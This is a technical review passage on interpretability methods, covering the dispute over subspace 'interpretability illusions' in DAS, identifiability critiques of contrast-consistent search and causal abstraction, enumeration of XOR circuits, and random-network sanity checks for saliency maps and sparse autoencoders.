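The arithmetic is right, and it's a fair warning that a 50% decrease isn't necessarily halfway to a change in behaviour. But the example starts from a near tie, and GPT-2 small is usually nowhere near one on this task. A 46.7% decrease from the average difference of 3.3 lowers the probability of Mary, counting only the two names, from about 96% to 85%. The preferred name stays the same, but confidence in it falls substantially. The objection is stronger for individual prompts that start close to a tie, because the published figure is an average of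 ratios and a small starting difference can produce a very large ratio.

Makelov and colleagues defend the logit measure by arguing that models spread a computation over several parts. Four heads write the position signal and three do most of the reading, so changing one part often won't flip the answer even if that part matters. A large change in the logit difference can reveal a contribution that interchange accuracy misses.

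The best evidence for this defence comes from the reply. Wu and colleagues trained DAS again, using the same model and the original data scripts, with 200 pairs of prompts. They obtained an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden activations, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. They then traced where the position signal enters:

- The residual stream going into layer 8 gave about 11%.
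- The output of layer 8's attention heads taken together gave about 48%.
- The residual stream coming out of the layer gave about 69%.
- Each of the layer's attention heads, taken alone, gave 0%.

Wang and colleagues had identified heads 6 and 10 as carrying the position signal in this layer, and Wu and colleagues agree that these heads matter most, since leaving either out of the combined set caused the largest drops. Yet head 6 alone scored 0%, and the two together scored less than 20%. If 4% counts as a failure to find relevant structure, then DAS also failed to find any in head 6, which both sides accept as part of the mechanism. A low interchange accuracy for a single part is therefore weak evidence that the part is uninvolved.

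That doesn't show that the MLP is involved. The evidence against its involvement is the whole-layer patch, the drop to 13.5% and the random-weights experiment, and Wu and colleagues don't discuss the random-weights experiment in their reply. They confirmed the accuracies of the two DAS directions but didn't repeat the comparison with the row-space part, from which the critics inferred a dormant pathway.

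They do object to part of the supporting evidence, arguing that the plots of how activations separate along the null-space and row-space parts are only correlational and can't support a causal claim. This is correct in general, but the experiment also includes patches along each part, and those patches show which part has the effect.

Their own conclusion has a similar weakness. They say the low accuracy suggests that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position. But interchange accuracy measures whether the model uses information, and information can be present without being used. The null-space part of the MLP direction clearly separates the two name orders, so a probe would easily find the information there, but the MLP seems to play no role in using it.

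The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both think that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the position signal and that this MLP contributes little. They disagree about whether DAS would have misled a researcher who didn't know the circuit. The GPT-2 small experiment doesn't show that it would have misled someone who demanded an interchange accuracy anywhere near 85%, because that person would have passed over the MLP. But someone who ranked parts of the model by their effect on the logit difference, as Wang and colleagues did in mapping this circuit, could easily have added the MLP to the explanation.

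A larger subspace narrows that gap only a little. In the preprint, the critics also trained DAS to find 100-dimensional subspaces. The one in the MLP reached 62% on the logit measure and 13% interchange accuracy. When they split each of its directions into a null-space and a row-space part and patched all the parts separately, those figures fell to 17% and 2%. Doing the same to a 100-dimensional subspace in the residual stream hardly changed its results. The effect therefore isn't limited to single directions, but 13% interchange accuracy is still too low to persuade anyone who expects 85%.

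### Directions that change one fact

The factual-recall experiment produced much larger effects. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts from the CounterFact dataset, covering eight relations, all of which GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. A pair might be the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, at a range of layers, they trained DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations that, when patched, would replace one answer with the other.

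Patching along these directions very often changed the model's answer outright, so the dispute over the logit measure doesn't apply here. The effect disappeared when the experimenters patched only the row-space part, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. The difference between the two prompts' activations aligned closely with the null-space part of the direction (cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment) and much less with the row-space part (about 0.4).

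Wu and colleagues write that they would not endorse this design. DAS has learned parameters, so like any trained model it needs many training examples and separate test examples. Here, one pair of facts served as both the training and the test data. The direction probably wouldn't work for any other fact. They add that such a direction supports the empty hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer. Any model that gives an answer fits that description at some level, so it's unsurprising that DAS can find a matching direction.

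This objection matters if the experiment is used as evidence about how GPT-2 XL stores facts. A direction fitted to one pair of prompts provides almost no such evidence, and the critics would agree, since they call these directions illusory. But the experiment is also relevant to their hypothesis that such directions exist in some pretrained transformer. A direction doesn't have to work on other facts to support that hypothesis, so the experiment supports it if one accepts a single pair of prompts as a test case.

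It is much weaker evidence about DAS used properly. The evidence on that question comes from the GPT-2 small experiment, which used new names and a new template for testing, and where the effect was weaker. In the ICLR version, Makelov and colleagues say the effect appears to be strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset, which is close to what the reply had argued. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the MLP direction in GPT-2 small reached 46.7% on prompts that DAS had not seen.

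The preprint has a more direct test of overfitting. The critics trained DAS on indirect-object prompts that used only two names and one template. The resulting directions did much better on those prompts than on varied ones, as one would expect. The critics had also expected that DAS could succeed at any layer with so little data, but layers far from the relevant heads still yielded only weak directions.

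### The link to fact editing

The factual-recall results bear on a separate puzzle about editing models. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact by altering the output matrix of one MLP layer. The change has rank one, which means that it has the form

$$W' = W_{\text{out}} + r\,q^{\top},$$

where $r$ and $q$ are vectors. For any hidden activation $h$, the edited layer adds $(q \cdot h)\,r$ to what it would otherwise have written. ROME chooses $q$ and $r$ so that the layer writes a vector producing the new answer when the subject comes up, and changes as little as possible otherwise.

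Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the strength of the causal tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well such edits would work there. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Edits could change a fact even at layers where tracing indicated that the model did not store it.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on dormant pathways. Let $a$ and $b$ be the hidden activations for the source and base facts. Patching along $v$ adds

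$$\bigl(v \cdot (a-b)\bigr)\,W_{\text{out}}v$$

to the layer's output at the patched token. Now set $r$ equal to this whole expression and choose any $q$ with $q \cdot b = 1$. The edited layer then adds exactly the same vector when its activation is $b$. Every one-dimensional patch of this kind therefore has a matching rank-one edit, and among the possible choices of $q$ there is one that disturbs other activations least.

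The patch and the edit match exactly at only one token. The patch is temporary, while the edit permanently changes the layer at every token, so they could have affected the model's answer differently. The critics compared them on their pairs of facts and found the differences negligible. If patching a direction in an MLP can change the model's answer even when that MLP doesn't store the fact, then editing the MLP can too, and a successful edit is little evidence of where the fact is stored.

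This shows that such edits exist. Explaining the finding of Hase and colleagues also requires evidence that ROME's own edits work this way, since ROME doesn't construct them from patches. The evidence connecting ROME itself to the null space is in the preprint but not in the ICLR version. The preprint starts from ROME's edits and approximates each one by an intervention along a single direction in the MLP. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the approximations behaved much like the edits, and without their null-space part they hardly raised the probability of the new answer. The intervention isn't quite a patch, since its vector can have any length, and the equivalence is approximate.

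The "illusion" here is the mistaken inference that a layer stored a fact because editing that layer succeeded. An edit can use any route that works, and according to the preprint, using a dormant pathway is not a defect in an edit. Wu and colleagues did not contest this part of the argument.

### Versions, dates and authors

The argument first appeared in 2023 as a post by Lange, Makelov and Nanda on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The three presented a version at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop and released the full preprint that November. Wu, Geiger and five colleagues posted their reply in January 2024, and the peer-reviewed version of the critique appeared at ICLR later that year.

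The two groups were in contact throughout. In the preprint, the critics thank Geiger for help with writing parts of the paper and for his "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". Wu and colleagues thank all three critics for comments on a draft of the reply. They call the critics' contribution extremely valuable but reject its central label.

By the ICLR version, Geiger had become the third of four authors, so he had co-written both a paper with "interpretability illusion" in its title and a reply arguing that the phenomenon is not an illusion. Neither paper explains this. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because the ICLR abstract is more guarded than the preprint's. The preprint's abstract says that the aims of changing a model's behaviour through a subspace and explaining that behaviour diverge. The ICLR abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches"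 to subspace interventions, and the remark about overfitting narrows the criticism further.

The preprint still lists three authors. It is longer than the ICLR paper, whose first page refers readers to it as the full version. Only the preprint includes the experiments with 100-dimensional subspaces, the two-name test of overfitting and the analysis of ROME's own edits. It therefore has the strongest evidence, but the ICLR paper states the claim more carefully.

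The ICLR paper doesn't cite the reply. It lists Geiger as an author and includes a warning about small datasets, but a reader who starts from the proceedings won't learn that the developers of DAS had published an objection to the interpretation or repeated part of the experiment.

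## Proofs that a method accepts too many explanations

Makelov and colleagues found their misleading directions by training DAS on particular models, so a defender could answer that a stricter threshold or a larger dataset would have prevented the mistake. A critic can also challenge the test itself by proving that almost any explanation would pass it. These proofs concern identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions rule out every other candidate.

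### Contrast-consistent search and the structure of truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a language model knows even when its output is false. Nobody can reliably label a model's knowledge, so they designed a probe that needs no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), appeared at ICLR in 2023 and works as follows:

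1. Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$).
2. Record the model's activations on both texts, and subtract from each the average over all texts with the same answer. This removes most of the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability $p$ that the text is true.

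For each question, training minimises

$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, rounded to yes or no.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled by such prompts, so this encouraging result comes from a single model.

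Burns and colleagues explained the method's success by the structure of truth. They argued that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, set out to refute this explanation. Their first proof takes two lines. Let $h$ be any rule that sorts questions into 0 and 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. The loss is then

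$$\bigl[h - (1-(1-h))\bigr]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0,$$

since either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. No probe can do better than zero, and this one answers every question according to the number of letters.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. For any probe and any rule $g$, there is a new probe that follows $g$ and has the same loss. It is built by replacing both of the original probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever its answer disagrees with $g$. The equality requires a small correction to the original loss, which favours low probabilities. For example, flipping probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the second term from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues consider this bias unmotivated and use a symmetric version.

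Both theorems are about which probes exist. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a linear probe may be unable to express a given rule, and training may not find one that does. The construction also requires the activations to encode, along a single direction, how $h$ combines with the answer "Yes" or "No". This is because $h$ depends only on the question, so it is the same for $x^+$ and $x^-$, and a probe that responded to $h$ alone would give both texts the same probability, which the loss penalises. Only experiments can show whether models encode such combinations for arbitrary rules.

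### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran those experiments on three models, including one that Burns and colleagues had used. In the first, they gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS then predicted the sentiment no better than chance. Instead, from many but not all random starting points, the probe perfectly separated the prompts by their final word. The model's activations evidently contain the required combination even for a distinction this arbitrary.

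Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion of the film rather than the reviewer's. The prompt gives a heavy hint by describing her as an expert whom everyone copies. A model trained to follow instructions gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. The researchers admit that they can't tell whether the probes track Alice's opinion or just whether two words in the text match.

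In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The prompt stated that she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would give on company texts, but did well on other topics. K-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the direction of greatest variation) are simpler methods that also need no labels, and they mostly still gave the right topic.

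The most natural test, which added no distraction, used questions about common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally improved the probes' accuracy. The choice of prompt had a less systematic effect in the other models.

CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, although PCA ignores consistency. Scott Emmons had already calculated from the original paper's figures that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. CCS's performance therefore seems to come mostly from the pairs of contrasting texts and little from the loss, which was supposed to capture the logic of truth.

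Burns anticipated part of this objection in a December 2022 post, a year before the critique. He accepted that other features might pass the test but expected them to be few enough for a researcher to list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues answer that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and that each such set of beliefs would be as consistent as the model's own. Neither side has counted these features in a real model. The critics' answer is plausible and the Alice experiments support it, but those prompts were designed to make one character's view prominent.

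With ordinary prompts, Farquhar and colleagues obtained accuracies in line with those of Burns and colleagues, whose first author they thank for comments. But their critique removed the reason to expect the method to keep working where nobody can check the answers, which is what it was designed for. Later work on the method has started from this criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as implicitly assuming that knowledge is the most salient feature left after step 2.

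### Causal abstraction with an unrestricted map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that methods based on intervention have the same problem as CCS, which is a probe, if the researcher may choose freely how to read the network.

Their target is causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with intermediate variables and checks whether patching the network has the same effect as changing those variables. An alignment map $\phi$ connects the two. It is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for each variable. To patch a variable, the researcher applies $\phi$ to the source activation $a$ and the base activation $b$, copies that variable's numbers from one list to the other, and converts the result back:

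$$b' = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(a)_{\text{variable}},\ \phi(b)_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

In DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and Sutter and colleagues ask what happens if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information.
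- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task fits the network perfectly, as long as the interventions use only values that some input could produce.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one variable in one layer, where $\phi$ can work like a lookup table. Because each input has its own activation, $\phi$ can map that activation to a pair of numbers, the value the variable should have and a code identifying the input. Patching replaces the value and keeps the code. If the new value is the same as the old one, $\phi^{-1}$ returns the original activation, and the network gives the right answer because it solves the task. If the value is different,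 the new pair belongs to no input, so $\phi^{-1}$ can be defined to return an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The patch therefore succeeds even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm, because the algorithm is built into the map.

Building such a map requires knowing how the network behaves on every input, which Sutter and colleagues call extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

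### What the maps learned in practice

The researchers replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, trained the same way. They first tested a small MLP that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both don't. With a rotation, the hypothesis that the network first compares the objects within each pair fitted the early layers much better than the third, which suggested where the comparison takes place. With the non-linear map, the hypothesis fitted almost perfectly at every layer, so the results no longer indicated a location. The most complex maps exceeded 80% interchange accuracy even on an MLP with random weights.

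Every trained map failed on one hypothesis, that the network copies the first object and works out the answer from there. Accuracy stayed near 50%, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for this hypothesis too. Sutter and colleagues think that their reversible network was too small to learn that map. Whatever the reason, the maps trained in practice don't fit every hypothesis.

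Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Their hypothesis had a single variable recording the order of the names. The non-linear map fitted it almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the experiment goes further than the theorem. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of a rotation followed the model's progress more closely.

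An experiment in the appendix limits what one can conclude from this. The learned map failed when the test prompts used names that hadn't occurred in the training prompts, whereas the residual-stream direction that DAS found in GPT-2 small did work on new names. Testing on new names can therefore catch at least some of the maps that merely memorise. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a crucial part, but they have no explanation for how well their maps generalised to new prompts with familiar names.

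They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes in advance that the model stores its variables linearly, but one who allows any map learns nothing when the method succeeds. They know of no principled compromise and note that an earlier debate about how powerful to make probes ended without one.

### The defenders' answer

Sutter and colleagues thank Geiger and Christopher Potts, another developer of DAS, for feedback. The following month Geiger published *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard. They build the restriction into their definition, so that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. They also connect the problem to an older argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that if one may pair physical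 states with computational states at will, saying that a system performs a computation becomes trivial. Philosophers such as David Chalmers replied that the pairing must respect causes and counterfactuals. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that this isn't enough when the map is unrestricted, even if the network and the algorithm match under every intervention.

So the defenders accept that some restriction is necessary, and they think the choice should depend on what we want explanations for, with generalisation and prediction as the best guides. They also doubt that the dilemma arises much in practice, because they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several results as counterevidence, including Engels and colleagues' finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger and his co-authors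 cite the same work as an example of a *linear* feature with more than one dimension. Both descriptions are defensible, because the circle is curved but lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. A group including Geiger and Potts found a clearer exception in small recurrent networks, which used a code that no linear map can separate. Linearity is therefore a reasonable assumption for language models, but it doesn't hold for all neural networks.

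Linear maps can also produce false explanations. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations fail to recover meaningful representations in some demanding tasks, while more flexible linear maps can connect unrelated features into a false variable. In one case, such a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Counting every explanation in a small network

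In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check the candidate explanations one by one, without using a flexible map. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they tried deleting each possible set of neurons and connections, and kept the remaining circuit if it still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in that circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. In the algorithm-first search, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the formulas' intermediate steps with 100% interchange accuracy.

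| Search | What passed | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Circuit-first | gate labellings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuit-first | circuits with a labelling, in total | 45,543 |
| Algorithm-first | perfect placements of the two formulas | 159 |

A single neuron can be labelled in more than one way. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we read any activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. Later layers rule out some of these readings but leave many others.

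As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit-first figures are minimums because the search skipped the densest circuits.

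These totals overstate the number of rival theories. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, and many readers would regard some of those as variants of one explanation. But both formulas for XOR also fitted the same network perfectly, and they describe different mechanisms. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

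XOR is also an unusually weak test, since an explanation has only four combinations of inputs to get right. The number of explanations fell when the networks had to compute several gates at once, though only up to four gates. This hints that more complex behaviour may rule out more explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Each becomes a circuit for the whole network when joined to the earlier layers. They concede that large language models may differ, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

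The defenders of DAS didn't need to dispute the counts, since they already expected several correct descriptions. Méloux and colleagues interpret the defenders' reply to Makelov and colleagues as pragmatic, meaning that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the model. On their reading, stating the goal resolves the dispute. That seems too quick, because finding 85 circuits contradicts a paper's claim to have found "the" circuit, even if any of them would do for someone who only wants control. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a similar distinction within the theory of causal abstraction, where exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine which part of the network represents which variable.

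### From an inadequate test to a false finding

A proof that many explanations would pass a test shows that passing isn't sufficient evidence for any of them, but a published explanation could still be right, since the correct one would pass too. To overturn a particular finding, a critic has to produce a rival explanation for that model and show that the evidence fits it at least as well. Farquhar and colleagues did this for their altered prompts. Sutter and colleagues didn't do it for any published DAS result, and nobody can repeat the enumeration of Méloux and colleagues on GPT-2 small to see whether the accepted account of indirect object identification has rivals.

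The proofs change what further evidence an author needs to provide, depending on where the surplus explanations come from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, separates two sources. Underspecification means that the data are too weak to distinguish between explanations, and the remedy is to narrow the range of explanations allowed. Overdetermination means that the network really contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to make more targeted interventions. CCS suffers from underspecification. Causal abstraction with an unrestricted map seems to as well, even though it relies on interventions, because an untrained network has no mechanism for the task, let alone several. If so, limiting the map to rotations or testing it on new names is the right kind of remedy. It would not help with the 85 circuits for XOR, each of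 which is already a plain subset of the network's own neurons and connections.

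## Random controls: from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

Two experiments described earlier used a random control. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, and Sutter and colleagues fitted alignment maps to untrained models. Both methods succeeded even though neither the MLP nor the models had learned anything. If any interpretability method explains a randomised network as well as a trained one, its success isn't evidence of what the trained network learned.

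An explanation of a trained network may still be true when a randomised network yields one that looks equally good, because a random network also computes something that can be described correctly. The control shows only that a good-looking explanation is not enough to infer that training produced the structure it describes. How strongly it shows this depends on what the experimenters randomised and how they judged the two explanations to be equally good.

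### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind is the gradient $\partial S_c/\partial x$ of the network's score $S_c$ for class $c$, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel of the image $x$. Guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures by discarding negative values as it passes the gradient back through the layers. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer, producing a coarse heat map. Researchers often judged such maps by eye and found them convincing when they outlined the object.

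Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't depend on whether a map looks convincing:

- **Model randomisation:** replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compare the maps before and after.
- **Data randomisation:** shuffle the labels of the training images, train the same architecture to memorise them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

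Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because randomising the upper layers hardly changed their maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which produces similar outlines without using the classifier. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network recognises birds by their shape, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

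Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task confounds these tests. Both maps depend on the same image, so if the object the classifier needs is also the most prominent thing in the picture, the maps can look alike even if the method responds to the model. They ran experiments on simple tasks of their own and concluded that some of the original findings may be artefacts of the tasks.

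Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two other problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. When experimenters randomise from the top, the lower layers keep their trained weights. Channels with large activations in those layers will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a correct map of the altered network should partly resemble the old one. Any change in the map also improves its score, whatever the cause, so maps made of uncorrelated noise score very well because one sample of noise doesn't resemble the next.

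Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes after the whole model is randomized, instead of comparing maps.

These replies narrow what the test can show. If a method's maps stay the same whatever the upper layers compute, and the task isn't causing the similarity, the method can't reveal what those layers learned. But a map that changes more isn't necessarily a better explanation, so the test can't rank the methods that pass it.

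### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same reasoning to SAEs. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with new random weights, drawn so that each weight matrix kept the mean and variance of the trained one;
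- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that tokens start with;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with its embeddings replaced by fresh noise at every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

The last version was a negative control, for which they expected interpretability scores at chance.

To score an SAE, they sampled 100 of its features. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to classify whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The randomised models scored far closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were broadly similar too.

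An SAE can find features with correct descriptions in a random transformer because the transformer still turns each word into a vector, and the same word in a similar context gives a similar vector. If one SAE feature is active whenever the word is "blue", then "the word blue" correctly describes that feature, even though the network has learned nothing about colour.

Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason why random layers could preserve this kind of structure. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few directions plus noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

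$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which has the same sparse $z$ and a new set of directions. In toy experiments, small random networks seemed to make some inputs even easier to describe sparsely. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure in the text or create it themselves.

They also looked for a difference that the standard scores might miss. For each feature, they computed the entropy

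$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to many tokens has a high entropy. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it tended to stay low, which suggests that their SAEs continued to find features for single words.

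So the SAEs found something different in trained models, but the interpretability score didn't reflect the difference. The score may even favour random networks, because a feature for one word is easy to describe. In the largest Pythia model, the trained version's scores appeared to fall in the later layers, where its features were less tied to single words. Entropy can't simply replace the score, because it was high throughout for the noise control, whose features presumably mean nothing.

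The controls also differ in how much learning they remove. New weights drawn with the old mean and variance keep the scale that training gave each matrix, and one version also keeps the embeddings. Only the model from before the first training step contains nothing learned. It resembled the trained model less closely than the other randomised versions, particularly in the total strength of its active features. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights explains this. Every version except the noise control still receives ordinary text, so the comparison measures what a transformer's training adds to the regularities of language rather than what an SAE would find in data without structure.

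The preprint was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It appeared at ICLR in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which moves the criticism from the autoencoders to the scores. The claim in the abstract also became more careful. An early version reports similar results "across model sizes and layers", while the ICLR version reports them "in many settings" and warns against relying on high aggregate scores alone. The new title fits the entropy result better.

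### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides which features are active on a given activation, and the decoder holds the directions that the SAE adds up to rebuild it. They introduced three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at random values, and training adjusts the encoder.
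- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts the decoder and the thresholds at which features become active.

They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, using 500 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 73,728 features. They repeated the comparison at layer 19 of Gemma and in the middle of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

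The comparison used four measures, including explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing scores 0.5. Probing selects the features that best separate texts by a concept, such as sentiment or language, and trains a classifier on them; guessing scores 0.5 here too.

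The editing measure comes from the RAVEL benchmark. The experimenters transfer some feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The table gives results for BatchTopK, one of the SAE designs they tested, at layer 12 with an average of 160 active features.

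| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| frozen decoder, directions matched to the data | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| frozen encoder, uniformly random weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

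The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 on interpretability, and the soft-frozen one averaged 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its features above 0.7. One of its better features was for the names of sports teams.

According to the February preprint's abstract, the controls "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single control in the table matches the trained SAE on every metric. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which scores only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.66 on probing.

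The gaps also look larger after subtracting the chance score. When probing with one feature, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above chance, the better frozen decoder 0.19 and the frozen encoder 0.14. With five features, the trained SAE scores 0.35 above chance and the soft-frozen decoder only 0.22.

Korznikov and colleagues used five features to answer the objection that an SAE might represent a concept through a group of features. They report that the best control scored 3% to 8% lower than the trained SAE, in relative terms. They think this gap is too small to support the objection, and add that researchers usually label and steer features one at a time. But choosing the best of several controls after seeing the results narrows the gap.

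An edit that changed nothing would get an editing score of 0.5, because it would never alter the intended fact and would always preserve the others. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, the trained SAEs scored about 0.53. Since the trained SAEs did hardly better than no edit in both cases, the controls' similar scores are little evidence about whether learned directions matter, and nearly all the evidence on editing comes from layer 12.

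With three training runs per variant, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing. Of the ten editing comparisons without a significant difference, six involve the soft-frozen decoder and four come from layer 19, where every score is close to the minimum. Three runs are also too few to conclude that variants perform equally when the difference between them isn't significant.

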